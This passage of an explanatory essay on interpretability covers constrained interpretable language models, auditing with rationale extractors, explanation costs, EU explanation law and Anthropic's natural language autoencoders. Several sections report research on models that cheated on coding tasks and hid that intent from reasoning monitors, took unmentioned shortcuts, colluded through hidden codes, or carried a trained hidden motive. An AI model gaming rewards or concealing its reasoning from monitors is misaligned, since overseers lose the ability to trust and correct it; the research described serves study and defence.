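Steerling-8B scored about 11% below the average of the other models before instruction tuning and 26% below it afterwards. It was trained less, which probably explains part of the difference. None of these models is close to the current leaders. The results show that a language model with these constraints can be useful, though the constraints may lower its performance.

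The design also created problems that had not appeared in small tests. During pretraining, the team gradually hid more of the text, up to about 80%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, peaked around the midpoint of training and then fell by about a quarter. Hiding less of the text and using better data later raised the score from 29.8% to 46.4%.

A small loss in performance can also mean that a constraint has little effect. Diederich (2025), in *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*, penalised a small GPT-2 model for attending across the boundaries between phrases. The best version's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was only 4% higher than the unconstrained model's, but its score for keeping to the boundaries was just 0.194, compared with 0.119 without the penalty. A stricter version scored 0.509, and its perplexity was 22% higher. The experiment used one small model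 fine-tuned on a single book, so it can only illustrate the point.

### When the opaque model saves more lives

High stakes can be a reason to use a black box, although they are also cited as a reason to avoid one. *Stop comparing spells* describes two hypothetical models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five measurements that doctors understand and detects 75% of cases. The other combines hundreds of measurements in ways nobody can fully interpret and detects 85%. Among 100 patients about to have a cardiac arrest, the opaque model would identify ten more. The review *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites a similar argument by Watson and colleagues, who hold that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque.

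*Stop comparing spells* replies that such gaps often arise because developers have invested too little in the interpretable alternative. That is a good reason to invest more in it, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to choose a model today.

Another reply is that the 85% may not hold up in use. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. Such a network can do well in testing and fail at a hospital with different equipment. This kind of error is easier to find in an interpretable model. But a trial at the new hospital could also reveal it, and if the opaque model still saved more lives there, the case for refusing it would be weak.

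Another reason to want a model that people can follow is that they can see what it leaves out. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could read the model would know to consider the seriousness separately. Even a faithful explanation of one person's score might never mention the omission.

Rudin's policy proposal is more modest than the argument about stakes. It would ban black boxes for certain serious decisions only where an interpretable model performs equally well. This avoids the intensive care dilemma, because nobody has to give up accuracy. But the proposal depends heavily on how often equally good models exist, and on someone making the effort to find them.

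### An explanation of a different model

Even a perfect interpretable model explains only itself. Whether this matters depends on which model the user is asking about.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lender's existing model rejects people because of where they live. The auditor trains a rationale extractor on past applications, using records of who repaid their loans as labels. The rationales show which parts of an application predict repayment, but nothing about the lender's model, which was not used in the training. Methods that Liu and colleagues call "data-centric" have this limit.

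The auditor could instead train the extractor with the lender's decisions as labels, but an extractor can reproduce those decisions for different reasons. Suppose the lender's model decides by postcode alone, and income would lead to the same decision for 950 of 1,000 applicants. An extractor that selects income would then agree with the lender's model 95% of the time, even though that model never used income. The auditor might therefore clear a lender that should have failed the audit.

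Rudin believes that something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the simple model depended on race and claimed that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS could produce similar scores without using race directly. A model that imitates the scores is therefore weak evidence of how COMPAS computes them, though COMPAS may still be unfair.

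The auditor would learn more by changing the postcode on an application and rerunning the lender's model, if the lender allows it. The objection is much weaker for the lender, because if it replaces its model with an interpretable one, the new explanations describe the model that makes its future decisions.

The auditor's problem is worse because many different models can be equally accurate. Rudin expects to find a good interpretable replacement for this reason, but it also means the replacement may work differently from the original. The team at Guide Labs cites research in which models with almost identical accuracy had opposite explanations for the same case, with a feature counting for a prediction in one model and against it in another. Both explanations can be faithful because each describes a different model.

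Rudin sees this variety as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. It is less reassuring for loan applicants, because one model might reject someone for a short credit history while an equally accurate one would approve the loan. A lender could also choose the model whose reasons look most respectable. The explanation would then describe that model correctly without showing that the lender was justified in choosing it.

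Guide Labs proposes setting the concepts and the meaning of a missing word before training. Explanations of all models trained this way would use the same terms, which would make conflicts between them easier to see. The explanations could still conflict, because two such models could give the same concept different weights.

### Changing the training without changing the architecture

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* argues that both sides of this debate have largely failed. Interpretable neural networks have often been less accurate, too specialised or only partly interpretable. Researchers have repeatedly proposed post hoc methods that others then showed to be unreliable. The paper also points out that many companies lack the expertise to build their own interpretable models, so they use existing black boxes and think about explanations later.

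Madsen and colleagues suggest keeping a general-purpose architecture and changing how developers train it. For example, developers can train the model on texts with missing words, as in the experiments with RoBERTa. This makes explanations somewhat easier to check, which is useful, without requiring anyone to assume that any of them is faithful.

Another option is to train a model so that a particular kind of explanation becomes faithful. This is riskier, because the result depends on what the training rewards, and training the explainer and the predictor jointly can reward them for colluding. Training them separately, as REAL-X does, removes that incentive, but the explanations may still fail on unfamiliar inputs.

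A model can also learn to explain itself in words. Madsen and colleagues consider this potentially quite dangerous, because people supply the examples of good explanations without knowing how the model works. Training then rewards explanations that people find convincing, whether or not they are faithful.

Pressure on an explanation can make it less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. Under enough of this pressure, the model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. Baker and colleagues recommend against strong optimisation pressure on written reasoning.

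Google later measured a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on 13 October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall did not mean that it took fewer. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

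Google's figures come from a single run, and written reasoning differs from attention weights or a list of concepts. But the same thing could happen with any explanation that a model can change without changing its behaviour. A concept bottleneck makes this harder by placing the explanation on the path to the output, although leakage and a remainder can still let the output depend on information outside the explanation. Developers who train a model to produce better explanations should therefore test them with a measure they did not use in training.

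## What developers, auditors and users can carry out

A lender may train its own model to assess loan applications, adapt one with public parameters, or send each application to a model that another company hosts. This choice largely determines which explanations the lender can produce.

| Who wants the explanation | Rationale extractor | Attention weights and gradients | Changing the input and rerunning |
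|---|---|---|---|
| Developer training a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company adapting open weights | Yes, with further training | Yes | Yes |
| Customer of a hosted model | Only as a chain of separate requests | Usually not | Yes |
| Outside auditor | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Usually |
| Person affected by a decision | No | No | Rarely |

A company using an open-weights model can do almost everything the original developer can. It can attach a selector, read the attention weights and compute gradients. It can also fine-tune the model on texts with masked words, so that deletion tests no longer give it unfamiliar input. Repeating the pretraining is usually too expensive, which rules out designs that require it, like Steerling-8B's, unless someone has already released such a model.

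Commercial interfaces to hosted models return text, and some have also returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The parameters, hidden states and attention weights normally stay on the provider's servers, so users can't inspect attention or compute gradients. Gradients from an open model on the same text are no substitute, because they describe the open model.

### What a customer can do without the weights

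A customer can still build a simple select-then-predict system by asking the hosted model to copy out the relevant passages of a document, then asking in a new request for an answer based on those passages alone. The exclusion guarantee holds for the second request. But the model read the whole document during the first request and may have chosen passages to fit an answer it had already reached. The passages also explain only the two-step system's answer, which may differ from the answer the model would give using the full document.

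To explain that answer, the customer has to change the document and compare the results. This takes many runs, because a hosted model can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose the model approves an application in 40 of 50 runs, and in 35 of 50 after the customer removes the postcode. The approval rate falls from 80% to 70%, but the standard error of the difference (the typical size of the random error) is about 9 points, so the fall could easily be chance. With 1,000 runs of each version, the standard error would be about 2 points, and the same fall would be very unlikely to be chance.

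If the interface returns the probability of "approve", a single run of each version may be enough. A single run doesn't work well when the model writes out its reasoning first, because the probability then depends on what it wrote in that run. If the provider has updated the model since the original decision, the test applies to a different model.

Outside auditors often have the same limits. Rerunning a model is a good way to check a suspicion, but the auditor must first have one. Madsen and colleagues describe a hiring system that rejected candidates for a clerk's job if they did not mention floor-buffing. Few auditors would think to test that term, and no standard fairness measure includes it. Word scores could reveal it in a successful application, but not in a rejected one, which lacks the term. Access to gradients therefore helps most with finding unexpected problems, which the auditor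 can then confirm by rerunning the model.

### The cost for one long document

Suppose a transformer with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer takes half a second to run one forward pass over a 10,000-token contract. A backward pass that computes only input gradients takes roughly as long, so a gradient for one output token takes about as long as two passes, or one second. Integrated Gradients with 50 steps takes about as long as 100 passes, or 50 seconds.

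| Explanation | One output token | Every token of a 200-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 passes, 1 second | 400 passes, over 3 minutes |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 100 passes, 50 seconds | 20,000 passes, nearly 3 hours |
| Deleting each of 100 passages in turn | 100 passes, 50 seconds | 100 passes, 50 seconds |

Deletion needs no more passes for the longer answer because one forward pass gives the probabilities of all 200 tokens. Gradient methods can reuse forward passes in the same way, which roughly halves the figures in the last column. They can also explain the answer as a whole by differentiating its total log-probability. That brings the total back to 2 or 100 passes but doesn't show which part of the answer depended on which part of the contract.

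Second-order methods need far more computation. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* masks each input token separately, which takes 10,000 passes for this contract, or about 83 minutes. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, the full Hessian would have about 1.7 quadrillion entries.

For attention, the main problem is memory. Each head computes a weight for every pair of positions:

10,000 × 10,000 × 32 heads × 32 layers ≈ 102 billion weights

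At two bytes each, the attention weights between all positions in the contract take up about 205 gigabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model's parameters. A contract twice as long would need four times as much. Fast attention programs such as FlashAttention compute the weights in small blocks and discard each block after use, so they never store the complete map. Developers can switch to slower code that stores it, or recompute only the weights they need. The weights from one output token to the whole contract take up about 20 megabytes, and those from all 200 tokens about 4 gigabytes. Rollout needs the weights between all positions, but averaging them across heads reduces the total to 6.4 gigabytes.

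Rationale extraction requires the most computing resources before anyone uses it. A selector and a predictor of this size need 32 gigabytes for their parameters, instead of the 16 needed for one model. During training, each document takes about three passes per model, because also computing gradients for the parameters doubles the work of the backward pass. Many predictors process all 10,000 positions, with zeros in place of the unselected words, so training takes about six passes per document instead of three. For 100,000 contracts, the extra 300,000 passes would be enough to run Integrated Gradients on 3,000 predictions.

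The extractor takes little compute to run. The selector processes the whole contract, but if the system removes the unselected words and keeps 10%, the predictor processes only 1,000 tokens. A prediction and its rationale together then take about 1.1 passes. A company that has to explain each of millions of predictions may need less compute with an extractor than with a post hoc method, if it can accept the loss of accuracy.

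### Who used explanations when researchers asked

In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation methods, and the rest discussed how their organisations used them. Most explanations went to the engineers who had built the models. The paper tabulates eight uses, of which five served engineers, the others served loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators, and none served the people affected by the decisions.

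Scores for input features were by far the most common kind of explanation, and Shapley values were the most common way to compute them. Several organisations also used gradients. One applied Integrated Gradients to a language model that flagged malicious reviews, so moderators could see which word mattered most. Another ranked the words of forum posts by gradient, then changed the top ones to find the smallest edit that reversed the model's label.

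A third organisation, which analysed video of drivers' faces, found that its detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. Gradient heatmaps helped the engineers find this sort of mistake in a single video, but they could not combine the maps from 100 million frames into anything informative.

The interviewees said explanations were not shown to the public because some methods were too slow, some might expose private training data, and the results often disagreed with what experts in the field believed. Organisations generally judged explanations by whether those experts agreed with them. This tests plausibility, and a false explanation could pass by hiding a fault in the model.

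Most of the organisations that already used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, so the interviews cannot be used to estimate how common each use was. The interviews also took place before large language models were widely used. For a follow-up paper, *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020) brought academics, companies, legal scholars and policymakers together for a day. They noted that little work had gone into getting such groups to discuss explanations with one another.

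### What EU law requires

Articles 13 to 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require a company to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" when it makes a decision about someone entirely by automated means and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) links the better-known phrase "right to explanation" to a recital, part of the regulation's preamble, which is not binding on its own.

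The EU's Court of Justice clarified the binding text in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit rating. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough to show which personal data the rating had used and how. A complicated formula would not meet this requirement, but the court suggested that explaining how much different data would have changed the result could.

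Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a human takes part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for recruitment and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system must provide these explanations, not the company that built it.

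The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this right. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has since postponed the main compliance deadline for these high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties on high-risk systems, so the new deadline alone does not determine when people can use the right. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the Act will take full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendments only bought time. The GDPR may change too, since the European Commission's November 2025 package also covers it (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

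None of the three kinds of explanation would meet these duties on its own, because each describes the model's calculation, while Article 86 also covers what the organisation did with the output. A loan officer may have overruled the model, for example, or approved its recommendation without reading the application.

The narrower question of which data mattered is also hard to answer with these methods. A rationale shows the data that reached the predictor, but the selector may have used other personal data to choose it. An attention map can give a high weight to a word that had no effect on the result. A gradient shows the effect of a tiny change, but the applicant wants to know whether another €5,000 of income would have led to approval. Shapley values have a similar problem. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues' 2019 paper, someone is told that their age decided 55% of an outcome, but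 not what the outcome would have been at a different age.

Rerunning the model with different data comes closest to what the court described. A lender can do this even with a hosted model, so lack of access to the weights doesn't excuse offering no explanation. But the lender chooses which changes to test, and it could report only those that make the decision look reasonable.

### Translating a model's internal activity into text

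Companies that train the largest models could add selectors or redesign layers, but some of their interpretability teams are concentrating on tools that work without changing the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully explaining how neural networks work and now prioritizes research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less by reading it. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues described a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

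Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that turns hidden states into text. The model under study stays frozen, and the developers train two modified copies of it. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the hidden state. Their training cost is

cost = average of ‖hidden state − reconstructed hidden state‖²

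The descriptions must therefore contain enough information to reconstruct the original hidden states. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in those states.

The arrangement closely resembles a rationale extractor, with one network producing text and another having to work from that text alone:

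| | Rationale extractor | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| First network | Selects words from the input | Writes new text about a hidden state |
| Second network | Predicts the label from those words | Rebuilds the hidden state from that text |
| Model being explained | The predictor itself | A separate, frozen model |
| Does the prediction depend on the explanation? | Yes | No |

This method doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, because the model is frozen and its predictions don't change. But the model never uses the description, so there is no guarantee that what the description leaves out had no effect on the prediction. The description also covers only one token at one layer, which may not be where the model reached its decision.

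In both designs, the two models can collude. A selector can use a full stop to mean "positive", and the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a similar code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training loss doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the hidden state. They discourage codes by first training both copies on ordinary summaries of text, and by penalising the verbalizer during training if its language drifts too far. The descriptions stayed readable, but they could still be misleading.

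A selector at least shows only words from the input, while a verbalizer can invent words. One description included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. People can catch such errors by checking the text, but they can't check statements about the model's reasoning this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and test them with other methods.

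One such test used a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between its outputs to the model's hidden state. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although the intervention worked only about half the time. This is good evidence that, at least in this example, the description captured something the model was using.

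The tool also helped with a harder task, in which the researchers had an AI agent audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that they had trained to have a hidden motive. The agent still missed the motive in most attempts, but it found it in 12% to 15% of them with the tool's descriptions, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools. With the descriptions, it did not need the data that had taught the model the motive.

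The tool's compute requirements limit how widely developers can use it. The verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for each hidden state. At 300 tokens each, describing one layer's hidden states for the 10,000-token contract would take 3 million tokens. Anthropic considered the tool impractical for large-scale monitoring during training, but used it in audits of two models before their release.

*LatentQA* trains a second model to answer questions about the first model's hidden states, such as whether the first model has a particular goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that models of this type could give confident but made-up answers, and that rewording a question could change their scores by 10%. The Jacobian lens instead averages gradients from many token positions to show which concepts a middle layer represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that noisy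 gradients at some positions spoiled this average. They got better results by grouping similar hidden states and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readings.

By December 2026, Anthropic was using tools that translate internal activity into text as the basis of monitors for deployed models. Lindsey reports that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

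Anthropic has released its training code and ready-made autoencoders for several open models, so people outside the company can study those models in the same way. Customers who reach Claude only through its interface cannot study Claude this way, because the verbalizer needs hidden states that the interface does not return.
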